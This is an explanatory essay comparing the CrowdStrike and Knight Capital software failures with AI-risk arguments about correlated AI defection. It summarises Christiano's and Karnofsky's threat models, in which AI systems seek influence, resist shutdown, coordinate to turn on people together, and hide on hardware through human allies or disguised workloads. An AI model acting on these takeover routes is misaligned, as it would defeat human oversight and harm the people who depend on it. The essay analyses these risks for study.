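# Mass outages from single software faults as evidence on recovering from correlated breakdown

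## Why are software outages cited in arguments about AI systems turning on people?

A software outage occurs when a fault in programs or settings stops computers or online services from working. Most outages affect one company, but a few affect thousands at once because those companies all run the same product or rent computers from the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in airlines, hospitals and banks. In November 2026 a fault that Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, called "plain old bad code" cut people off from Outlook, Teams and more than a dozen other Microsoft services. A fault within a single firm can also be ruinous, as when a software error caused the trading company Knight Capital to lose $460 million in 2012.

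A *shared component* is a program, setting or service that many organisations depend on at the same time. If it fails, they may suffer a *correlated breakdown*, in which they all fail together and have nobody to cover for them.

Some researchers who study AI risk expect people to hand much of the economy to AI systems, and they worry that many of those systems might one day act against the people they work for at about the same time. This is called *AI defection*, and it is deliberate, unlike a malfunction. It has never happened across a whole economy, so there is no direct evidence on whether people could recover from it. Software outages at least show many systems failing together, and the companies responsible often publish detailed accounts afterwards.

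### The point past which recovery fails

The usual starting point is *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half describes a slow decline in which institutions chase whatever they can measure. Outages are relevant to the second half, which describes a sudden breakdown.

Developers train AI systems by trying out enormous numbers of candidate behaviours and keeping the ones that score well. Christiano argues that a system seeking influence for its own ends would also score well, because good scores earn it trust and wider use. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it "very plausible" that it would do so by default. Testing for good behaviour may not help much, since the tests also favour systems that are only good at appearing to behave well.

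At first, AI systems gain influence by being useful. Now and then one goes badly wrong. Christiano's examples are an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists attempts to shut it down. People fix these failures as they come up. But if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so never have the scare that would justify expensive precautions. Meanwhile, dependence on automation keeps growing until "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

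Past that point, a system that used to behave because misbehaviour would get it switched off does better by taking what it can during the breakdown. Christiano expects the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his account, a few systems fail, which changes the conditions other systems were trained for, so those fail too, and frightened people make things worse.

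He gives neither a date nor a size for the threshold. The threshold must depend on how much stops at once and how fast people can restore what stopped without help from whatever has failed. An outage lets people measure both on a smaller scale.

One reader objected under the post that AI systems were unlikely to all turn at once, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so should police each other. The world might not survive every national leader launching a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. In a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described how AI systems could turn together. While people are in control, a lone AI system that misbehaves loses, because other AI systems oppose it or alert someone. Once joint action could succeed, joining in makes sense for each system if and only if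 the others join too. The situation is then stable if none join or if all do, as in a population that might or might not revolt, and a shock such as a war can tip it from one state to the other. Christiano added that if developers penalise every small misdeed they catch during training, systems may learn to behave, or they may learn that only a very large misdeed is worth trying.

Christiano considers such outcomes possible but does not predict them. In the talk he put their probability at "tens of percent", and in the comments on the 2019 post he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought that people would probably have been OK if every deep-learning system of February 2023 had turned hostile at once. That judgement applies only to the systems in use at that date. By November 2026, according to Gongloff, AI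 was writing at least 30 per cent of Microsoft's new code.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a blunter case in June 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside the question of why AI systems would attack anyone and asks who would win if they did. He thinks their sheer numbers would be enough for them to win, even if they were no smarter than people.

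The calculation is based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would take. If training the first such system uses 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, then training uses as much computing as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same hardware to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines, which would allow still more copies to run.

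The inputs are uncertain. The assumed running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and switching only that input to the central estimate would cut the count to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise the count, mainly because human-level AI would then arrive later and cost more to train.

Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder the AI systems by unplugging servers, but he expects the systems to find hardware that would stay on, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent it or by making a company's own machines appear to be doing normal work. He argues that AI systems from rival companies would not keep each other in check if they prefer each other's goals to ours. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since in revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see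 a chance of winning.

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the copies coordinating, which he discusses only briefly (a footnote suggests that they could email each other). But his numbers make the comparison with outages closer, because three hundred million copies of one system are like a shared software component and all have the same flaws.

### What the CrowdStrike crash added

Writers on AI were discussing the July 2024 crash within days. In *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described a progression that starts with an AI system causing the same kind of accident by writing faulty code that nobody catches. Next, an AI system writes harmful code on purpose. He also concluded that having people use different AI systems is safer if the danger is that all of them fail together, but not if one rogue system is enough for a catastrophe, because more variety means more chances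 of getting one.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* argues that CrowdStrike's engineers understood their software and could learn from the crash, whereas the makers of a complex AI system might learn almost nothing from its failure.

People have drawn two different lessons from outages like this one. The hopeful one is that a society can survive a correlated breakdown, since thousands of organisations lost their computers in a morning and nearly everything came back. Most companies had returned to business as usual within about a week, according to Yahoo Finance's *Here's what the CrowdStrike outage exposed about our connected world* (2024).

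In the CrowdStrike outage, one small mistake stopped thousands of organisations. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, describe the infrastructure as "filled with single points of failure". People worried about AI argue that a capable system trying to cause damage could do far more than a careless mistake did.

### Some software terms

Both readings depend on how faults enter machines and how engineers remove them. Suppose a company sells payroll software to 400 employers.

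The software runs on *servers*, computers that do work for other computers over a network. Each employer has its own servers, all of which the company rents from a cloud provider. Cloud providers group their data centres into *regions*, each in one part of the world and built to keep running if another fails. In July 2026, a bug cut off Microsoft's West US data centre from the rest of its network, which by Gongloff's account caused hours of outages across North America.

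The *control plane* is the part of a cloud service that configures and directs the machines doing the work. If the payroll company asks for ten more servers, the control plane finds and starts them. When the control plane fails, servers that are already running can often carry on, but nobody can add, move or reconfigure any, sometimes not even the engineers trying to fix the failure.

An *update* is a change, often including new code, that a software maker sends to programs its customers already have. A *configuration file* holds settings that a program reads, such as tax rates or the address of a bank's computer, and a wrong line in it can stop the program just as bad code can. According to an analysis of the CrowdStrike crash published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, the internet company Akamai had a similar problem some 20 years earlier and dealt with it through a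 technique called crash rejection. In essence, a program that crashes on reading a new file refuses that file the next time it starts.

Large software makers can install updates directly on customers' machines. As Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out, customers therefore have to trust both the maker's security and its testing.

A *staged rollout* limits the damage if that trust is misplaced. The payroll company might send an update to four employers, wait, and send it to the other 396 only if nothing goes wrong. A *rollback* undoes a change by returning to an earlier version that is known to work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Cybersecurity Expert's Perspective on the CrowdStrike Incident* lists gradual rollouts and rollback procedures among the precautions organisations should have in place. Neither solves every problem. For example, a machine that can't start can't receive the older version,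 and a rollback can't recover a salary already paid into the wrong account.

### Four intervals

People often give the length of an outage as one number, which hides most of what matters for recovery. It helps to split the history of a fault into four parts:

- The *dormant period* runs from the introduction of the fault to the moment it first does harm.
- *Detection time* runs from first harm to the point where someone responsible knows that something is wrong.
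- *Containment time* runs from detection to the point where the harm stops spreading.
- *Restoration time* runs from containment to normal service for nearly everyone affected.

Suppose the payroll company sends all 400 employers an update with a mistake in it. The mistake does nothing until an employer's month-end pay run begins, when it crashes the employer's server. The numbers here are invented.

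| Moment | What happens | Interval just ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:00 | The update reaches all 400 employers | |
| 31 March, 10:00 | The first employer starts its pay run and its server crashes | Dormant period: 29 days |
| 31 March, 10:25 | The engineer on duty sees crash reports and realises something is wrong | Detection: 25 minutes |
| 31 March, 11:40 | The company blocks all further pay runs; 150 servers have crashed | Containment: 75 minutes |
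| 3 April, 11:40 | 148 of the 150 employers can pay their staff normally | Restoration: 72 hours |

A news report would probably call this a three-day outage and leave out the 29 days when the fault was dormant, although a rollback at any time in that period would have prevented the outage. A staged rollout with a week's wait would not have caught the mistake, because nothing goes wrong until the end of the month.

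Containment and restoration can also take very different amounts of time. One engineer can block the pay runs with a single command, sparing 250 employers. Repairing the other 150 takes more than fifty times as long if technicians have to restart each server by hand. Restoration counts as complete once nearly everyone has recovered, because a few stragglers can take far longer than the rest. After the CrowdStrike crash, Delta Air Lines was among the businesses still recovering days later, according to ABC News' *Technology's grip on modern life*.

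### Accident, attack and defection

The payroll mistake is an accident. It does not change in response to what the engineers do, so once they block the pay runs, the runs stay blocked.

If an intruder had planted the same mistake on purpose, the table could look identical up to 10:25 on 31 March. After that, an intruder who still had access to the company's systems could read its messages, see the block coming and set off something else. Some attackers instead release a destructive program and leave, and the defenders then face something close to an accident, though probably a more harmful one. Mowshowitz thought that a malicious version of the CrowdStrike update could probably have wiped the computers permanently.

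Intent also changes which precautions work. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, redundant components make a large system less likely to fail from a random fault but more likely to fail from an intentional one. For example, a spare server protects against a failed disk. But if the spare runs the same software, it doesn't protect against someone who has found a hole in that software, and it may give them a second way in.

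When AI systems defect, the harm is intended and the response meets resistance, as with an attacker who stays in the network, but the attacker is the software itself. "Intended" here means, whether or not the system has feelings, that it chooses actions because they lead to the harm, or to control, and chooses different ones when people block the first. In Christiano's picture of a heavily automated world, AI systems also do most of the work of catching misbehaviour by other AI systems, so an engineer responding to an outage might be relying on one of the defecting systems for crash reports.

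In *What failure looks like*, Christiano concedes that the immediate effects of AI systems turning on people might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary breakdown of a complex, brittle system. The key difference, in his view, is that powerful systems would still be seeking influence afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them.

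## What did the CrowdStrike update break, and how long did repair take?

CrowdStrike's main product is the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike tries each new version of the program on its own machines and then on early adopters before general release, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sends out *channel files*, configuration files with patterns for the sensor to look for, so that it can react quickly to new kinds of attack. In July 2024 CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for channel files, and one of them, number 291, caused the crash.

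### The twenty-first value

Version 7.11 of the sensor, which CrowdStrike released to all customers on 28 February 2024, could look for attacks that misuse *named pipes*, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. To describe such an attack, CrowdStrike's analysts entered a pattern in each field of a kind of form, which the company calls a template type. The sensor compared each pattern with a piece of data about the pipe. The form had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 pieces of data, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

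The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field held a *wildcard*, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor then never looked up the 21st value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there, and none of the four sets of patterns it sent to customers in March and April used the field.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of patterns, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A checking program, the Content Validator, passed the file because it compared the file with the form, which had 21 fields, and not with what the sensor supplied. CrowdStrike relied on that check and on the clean record of earlier files, and did not first run the new patterns in a working sensor.

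On a customer's computer, the crash then went like this:

1. A program created a named pipe, and Windows notified the sensor.
2. The sensor drew up a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each piece of data.
3. To check the new pattern, the sensor read the 21st entry of this 20-entry list. This is an *out-of-bounds read*, which picks up whatever happens to lie in memory after the end of the list.
4. The sensor treated that leftover number as an address. The code did check that the address wasn't zero, which would have meant there was nothing to read, but the leftover number wasn't zero.
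5. The address led to no valid memory, so the read failed and Windows stopped.

In an ordinary program, this mistake would have crashed only that program. But part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of Windows that controls everything else. Code there "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Security companies accept that risk because kernel code can monitor every program, starts early enough to catch malware that loads before other programs, and is hard for an intruder to switch off.

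Microsoft confirmed from crash reports that CrowdStrike's driver (the part of the sensor that runs in the kernel) had made an out-of-bounds read. Microsoft did not trace how the file had caused it, so the explanation about 21 fields and 20 values comes from CrowdStrike alone. CrowdStrike did publish a printout of the memory from one crashed machine, which shows 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

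### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July and replaced it with a harmless version at 05:27 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Those 78 minutes cover both detection and containment, which can't be separated because the review doesn't include the time staff first noticed the crashes. The mismatch had been dormant on customers' machines for 142 days, since 28 February.

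*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Microsoft receives only a sample of crash reports, and only from customers who choose to send them. Over the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file, 8.5 million crashes is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. At that rate, the update would have crashed over a million computers even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file after ten minutes.

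The true rate must have varied, because a computer had to be switched on and connected to receive the file. The file went out at 5:09 in the morning London time, and an office PC switched on there at nine received only the harmless version. In Sydney it was just after two on a Friday afternoon. Servers run day and night, so they were exposed everywhere. The time of day therefore affected the total considerably, and a release at noon in Europe might well have crashed more machines.

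### Why withdrawing the file repaired nothing

The harmless version protected computers that had not yet received the faulty one. Computers that had crashed still had the faulty file on disk. When such a computer restarted, the sensor loaded early in the start-up, read the file again and crashed Windows at the next notification about a named pipe. The computer often crashed before it could get online to fetch the harmless version.

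Some machines could download the corrected file before they crashed again. The first instruction in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) is to restart the computer to give it a chance to do so, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi. Crash rejection might have ended the loop for the other machines, because the sensor would have refused the faulty file at the second start.

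For a machine that kept crashing, someone had to remove the file by hand. Microsoft's instructions, reproduced in BugZero (2024), were to start Windows in safe mode (which loads only the essentials) or in its recovery environment, open the CrowdStrike folder, delete any file whose name began with C-00000291, and restart.

This is easy to do on one machine, but if it took ten minutes of someone's time per machine (an invented figure), repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million hours, or some 177,000 eight-hour days. Repair took days rather than years because the machines belonged to many organisations whose own staff could work at the same time. Microsoft also sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, and CrowdStrike sent its own staff.

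Customers can't physically access servers they rent from a cloud provider, so CrowdStrike suggested detaching the server's disk, connecting it to a healthy server, deleting the file there and then moving the disk back. Customers who had a saved copy of the disk from before 04:09 UTC could restore that instead. This was a true rollback, though they presumably lost whatever the server had stored since the copy was made.

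### Locked disks

Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that a thief can't read them. Windows has a built-in system for this called BitLocker. Starting an encrypted machine in recovery mode to delete a file generally requires its *recovery key*, a long code that is different for each machine. People don't normally need this key, so few have it to hand.

TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the outage itself kept some organisations from getting their BitLocker keys. Companies usually keep the keys in a central system, and if that system ran on Windows servers with the same sensor, it could have crashed too. Technicians would then have had to repair those servers before they could start on the laptops. A workaround that didn't need the key began to circulate on social media on the Friday, and CrowdStrike published similar guidance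 on 20 July, calling it experimental.

Better tools arrived over the weekend. On 21 July, CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) described a tool for preparing a USB stick that deleted the file automatically. This reduced typing, but someone still had to carry the stick to each computer, restart the computer, press a key to start from the stick and, on an encrypted machine, enter the recovery key.

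Microsoft's *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices* (2024) also describes a safe mode option that was less likely to need the recovery key but required an administrator account on the machine. Computers that couldn't start from a USB stick could load the repair over the office network if a suitable repair server was within reach. If all else failed, technicians could wipe the machine and reinstall Windows.

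CrowdStrike introduced what it called automated techniques on 22 July. On 23 July, four days after the crash, it added the faulty file to a list of known threats in its cloud service, so that a crashing machine with a good network connection might remove the file by itself. This was the closest thing to a remote repair. Commercial customers got the change automatically, but government customers on a separate cloud had to ask for it.

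By 22 July CrowdStrike was warning customers that criminals were circulating a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software, and it later found fake versions of its own crash-reporting tool. Staff hurrying to follow unfamiliar instructions therefore also had to check where the instructions came from.

### What 97 per cent means

CrowdStrike measured recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors in contact with its servers to the number before the update. It reported that more than 97 per cent were online by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, and about 99 per cent by the same time on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the 29 July figure was hardly distinguishable from normal. If 29 July is the end point, restoration took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update.

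These percentages are shares of all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. Some computers were switched off during the 78 minutes, and others ran a sensor version older than 7.11, which the file didn't affect. These computers were all online on 24 July without repair, so people had repaired less than 97 per cent of the crashed machines by then.

How much lower depends on the total number of sensors, which CrowdStrike did not publish alongside the percentages. If *N* is the total, *C* the number that crashed and *s* the share online, and if every missing sensor is on a machine that crashed, then the repaired share of the crashed machines is

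1 − (1 − *s*) × *N* / *C*

The table takes *C* as 8.5 million. The totals in its left-hand column are invented.

| Total Windows sensors | Online just after the crash, with no repairs | Crashed machines repaired when 97% are online | Crashed machines repaired when 99% are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 17 million | 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 34 million | 75% | 88% | 96% |

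With 34 million sensors, CrowdStrike could have reported 75 per cent online before anyone had repaired a machine, and about a million computers would still have been down on 24 July. That is still a good recovery for less than six days. But the percentages make the early stages, when most of the harm probably occurred, look better than they were. CrowdStrike published no figure for the first four days and said only that many systems came back within hours.

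The measure can also err in the other direction, since some missing sensors may have been on computers that someone had switched off or retired. A sensor that is online shows only that the computer has started, not that the business that depends on it is working again.

### Hospitals

The best independent measurement comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, were already probing American hospitals' computers over the internet to spot ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. They analysed the results from 5 July to 3 August 2024.

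The researchers used two kinds of probe on hospitals that run Epic, a widely used patient-record system. Every three hours they checked which of a hospital's internet addresses responded, and counted the hospital as disrupted if the number fell at least two standard deviations below its usual level over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours they checked whether the connection points other software uses to reach patient records were responding.

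Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption straight after the update. The address probes detected 553 of them and the record-system probes 299, with 93 detected by both. Of the 1,098 services that went down, the researchers classed 239 as directly concerned with patients, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring unborn babies. They couldn't identify a clinical purpose for more than half, some of which were services like donation pages.

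Recovery was much quicker than CrowdStrike's repair curve might suggest:

- In the address probes, 321 hospitals (58.1 per cent) recovered within 6 hours and 43 (7.8 per cent) took more than 48 hours. That leaves roughly a third somewhere in between. The paper refers to the 321 and the 43 as services in one place and the 43 as hospitals in another, but the percentages fit the 553 hospitals.
- In the record-system probes, which covered 52 hospital organisations, the median downtime was 5.1 hours, and half of the downtimes were between 2.5 and 8.1 hours.

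The figures are coarse, because a probe every two and a half hours can't time a five-hour outage precisely. They also cover only systems that respond to probes from the internet, which tend to be servers that a technical team would repair first. A hospital could have restored its record system within hours and still had hundreds of dead computers on its wards. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that the figures could also overstate the disruption, because staff inside a hospital may still have been able to use a system that had stopped responding to outsiders.

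The researchers also attribute the disruptions to CrowdStrike because of their timing, but some hospitals have computer trouble on any day. This hardly affects the result for record systems, since they counted about 6 outages on an ordinary day before the update and 128 on 19 July. They report no such comparison for the address probes, which were the only evidence for 460 of the 759 hospitals, so the 34 per cent figure is less certain than the record-system result.

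### Delta and the other airlines

Airlines give a cleaner comparison, because several large ones received the same file on the same night. The disruption eased within a day at the other major American carriers but continued at Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024). Delta cancelled more than 1,100 flights on 22 July, three days after the crash. It estimated its losses at $500 million or more and blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

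Delta pointed to the scale of the damage. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told CNBC that the airline had 40,000 servers to "retouch and reset", as Skift (2024) reported. In its October lawsuit, Delta Air Lines (2024) accused CrowdStrike of forcing "untested and faulty updates" on its customers. CrowdStrike's own report partly supports the accusation of too little testing.

CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster than Delta, according to Fortune (2024). He said that Delta, which had threatened to sue, was wrongly blaming CrowdStrike for the airline's own decisions about its computers. CrowdStrike also said that Delta had not accepted its offer of on-site help.

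*Response to Letter Regarding CrowdStrike Outage* (Cheffo, 2024), a letter from Microsoft's lawyer to Delta's, says that Microsoft offered free help every day from 19 to 23 July and that Delta turned it down each time. According to the letter, when a Microsoft employee checked in on the morning of 22 July, someone at Delta replied that things were "all good". Cheffo wrote that Delta had most trouble restoring the system that tracks and schedules its crews, which ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, and not on Windows. His preliminary view was that Delta had apparently not modernised its computers as its competitors had.

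All of these accounts come from companies that were suing or expected to be sued, and Cheffo hedged his main claims with "likely" and "apparently". iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US Transportation Department investigated the disruption and closed the case. Delta's lawsuit was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

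Delta may have had an unusually large number of servers to repair and also been slow to accept help. If Cheffo is right about the crew system, the faulty file can't have crashed that system directly, but the system may have depended on data from machines that did crash. Unlike a bank, an airline also has planes and crews that end up in the wrong cities after a day of cancellations. Even once its computers are repaired, it has to work out a new plan for all of them before flights can run normally. The faulty file was the same for all the airlines, so the difference between one day and five came from the airlines themselves.

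## Why did Knight Capital lose $460 million before anyone stopped its software?

On 1 August 2012, software at the stock-trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned without crashing, and for 45 minutes it bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. Closing the resulting positions cost the firm over $460 million. Its revenue for the previous quarter had been $289 million, as Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*.

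Knight, based in Jersey City, carried out share orders for brokers and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The fullest account of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the order's findings.

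### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. If a customer wanted 300 shares, for example, the router might send three orders for 100 each.

Knight's order router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was filled, but this did no harm for seven years because it never ran.

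Knight wrote new router code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to launch on 1 August 2012. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed. Installing the code in stages could hardly have exposed the mistake, because presumably no orders carried the flag until the programme began.

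When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

Some market experts partly blamed the exchanges. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the NYSE had already made 35 rule changes that year and that the SEC had approved the new programme only a month before it started. NYSE officials replied that the details had been public since October 2011 and that Knight had tested the system successfully. Knight's rivals faced the same deadline and don't appear to have had similar trouble.

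### From 212 orders to $6.65 billion of shares

Only 212 customer orders went through Power Peg, but the router made over 4 million trades from them, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second. Some accounts, including the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders sent. The SEC's order gives it as the number of completed trades and describes the number of orders sent only as "millions".

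Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In 74 other stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't have and would need to buy.

Knight's own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. It then had to sell shares for less than it had paid and buy back others for more than it had sold them for. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, or "$10 million a minute", as Popper put it. The firm later reported a trading loss of $457.6 million and a total cost of $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. The loss was about 7 per cent of the value of the unwanted positions.

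### Ninety-seven emails

Knight could have prevented the loss before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, some pre-market orders for the new programme caused an internal system to send automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened.

Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Power Peg's name appeared in the emails an hour and a half before the function did any harm, though a reader might have been puzzled, since Knight had not used it for nine years. Nobody used the emails to find the cause after the market opened either.

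Senior staff noticed positions piling up within minutes of the market opening, but containing the problem took most of the 45 minutes. The positions appeared in an internal account, the 33 Account, which collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions were coming from. Knight also had no procedures for handling a serious incident, and its technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading.

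Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg available on those servers too, and further orders carrying the flag set it off there. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem". Its order doesn't give the time of the removal, so it can't be used to work out how much of the loss came from this step.

The rollback was an understandable mistake, since the new code was the obvious suspect and reverting to an earlier version is a standard remedy. It helps only if the earlier version works in current conditions. Knight's had worked for years because no order carried the flag, and now orders did. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but staff had no guidance on when to do that.

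### The missing limit

The law already required Knight to have an automatic brake. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), such a broker must have controls designed to:

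- reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had no limit for the whole firm that could block orders automatically. The controls it did have failed for different reasons:

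| Control at Knight | Why it didn't stop the trading |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The customers' orders were fine; the excess arose inside the router |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Nothing automatic happened when the account passed it |
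| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

Knight's positions grew to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. If they had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed the limit within the first second. They probably grew more slowly at first, with only one server malfunctioning, but even at a hundredth of the average rate they would have passed it in less than a minute and a half.

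A limit for the whole firm would have had to be much higher than $2 million to avoid blocking ordinary business. At the average rate its positions grew, Knight would have reached a hypothetical limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds. A 7 per cent loss on those positions would have been $7 million.

Knight knew how to build an automatic shutoff, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit. It had also been warned in October 2011, when staff left test data in a system after a weekend exercise and the system used it to generate price quotes on the Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others had the same weakness. Simply comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would have caught the fault in August 2012.

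In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule, though he believed he was certifying that its controls did comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Why a rollback couldn't recover the money

After the CrowdStrike crash, deleting one file generally got a computer working again. At Knight, repairing the software could only prevent further trades, because the router had already traded with other parties, who now had the shares or the money.

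The exchange could cancel trades only under strict rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reported that the NYSE reviewed irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, where the price was at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose to $14.76, according to MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) lists the cancelled Wizzard trades as those at $4.68 or above, so anyone who had sold to Knight at $4.60 kept the profit.

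Knight wanted to cancel more trades to reduce its losses, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the campaign group Better Markets (2012). The SEC's decision was defensible because cancelling more trades would have moved part of the loss from Knight to people who had made ordinary trades and might already have acted on them.

### What survived

The rest of the market kept working. The NYSE said its systems had operated normally, including the circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too sharply. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement, summarised by the law firm CMS (2012), that these halts had helped limit the damage. Knight told clients that morning to send their orders elsewhere, and it was making markets again when trading opened the next day, according to The TRADE.

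Knight's finances were in far worse shape than its software. Its shares fell by 32 per cent on the Wednesday and another 63 per cent on the Thursday. Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and the firm depended on funding that lenders could withdraw overnight. On Monday 6 August, investors paid $400 million for shares convertible into about 73 per cent of the company, according to a notice by Knight Capital Group (2012). The firm skipped the usual shareholder vote because it thought the delay might ruin it. The following year it merged with Getco, another trading firm.

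Knight was about as large a part of the market as a single trading firm could be, but its failure was not a correlated breakdown. Clients could send their orders to rivals because the rivals' software was working, and investors could put $400 million into Knight because they hadn't lost it the same morning. If Knight's main competitors had been running the same router, both kinds of help would have been harder to find.

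Other investors also bore some of the cost. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) studied a trading glitch at what it calls a high-frequency market-making firm. Prices took a day to return to normal, but large investors' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week. The firm is almost certainly Knight, which Sağlam had studied in an earlier paper described by the brokerage Themis Trading. Knight said that its clients "were not negatively affected", as quoted in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*.

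### The five-second pause of 2010

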